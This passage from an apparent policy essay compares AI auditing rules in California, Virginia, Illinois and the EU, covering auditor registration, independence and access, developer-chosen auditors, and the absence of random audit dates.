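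California and Virginia are trying to build up the AI auditing profession. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes two new California measures, one to develop standards for auditors and another to create a state register. California will prohibit unregistered auditors from working, although it doesn't require frontier developers to be audited. Registration should keep out unqualified firms, but it could worsen the shortage of auditors at first. Virginia has ordered a study of how to license auditors.

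Independence rules further reduce the number of eligible auditors. In Illinois, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. When the Commission appoints an expert, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. So if one of the six companies hires an auditor under the White House accord in December 2026, the Commission might find that auditor less acceptable throughout 2027.

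Illinois lets developers choose their auditors, whom they also pay, so an auditor that wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. The Transparency Coalition, a campaign group, compares AI auditors to accounting firms, whose reputation depends on honest work. It cites Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving the accounts of Enron, an energy company that had committed fraud. But the trial in Gujarat found that auditors whom factories chose and paid missed most violations, even though they could in theory lose their licences.

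Illinois could follow the Gujarat reform by assigning auditors itself and paying them from a central fund. It already charges large developers a share of the cost of administering its law, and it could collect the auditors' fees from them the same way.

Auditors have better access in Illinois than they have had in voluntary reviews, because they have a right to all materials reasonably necessary for their work. The developer may still require them to read documents on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These restrictions protect trade secrets and model weights, but they slow the audit and make it harder for a second team to check the findings.

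### No random dates

None of these laws or pledges uses random audit dates. In Illinois and under the White House accord, the developer hires the auditor and so knows roughly when the work will begin. The quarterly reports in the states follow a schedule that the developer helps set.

More frequent checks are starting to appear in the private market, but they aren't random either. Desai describes a joint offering from AICPA, the American accountants' association, and AIUC, a certification body. It combines a standard examination of a company's security controls with quarterly technical tests of AI agents.

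In the EU, the Commission can choose when to evaluate a model, so there is no fixed date for a developer to look up. But the developer gets plenty of warning, because the Commission must first consult a board of member states and then send the developer a request that explains its reasons and sets a deadline for access. The Commission may also begin with a formal discussion of the developer's safeguards.

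After that, the Commission can require the developer to switch off logging of how the Commission uses the model, to the extent necessary to protect the evaluation. The developer would then know that an evaluation was under way, but not what the evaluators were testing or on which days.
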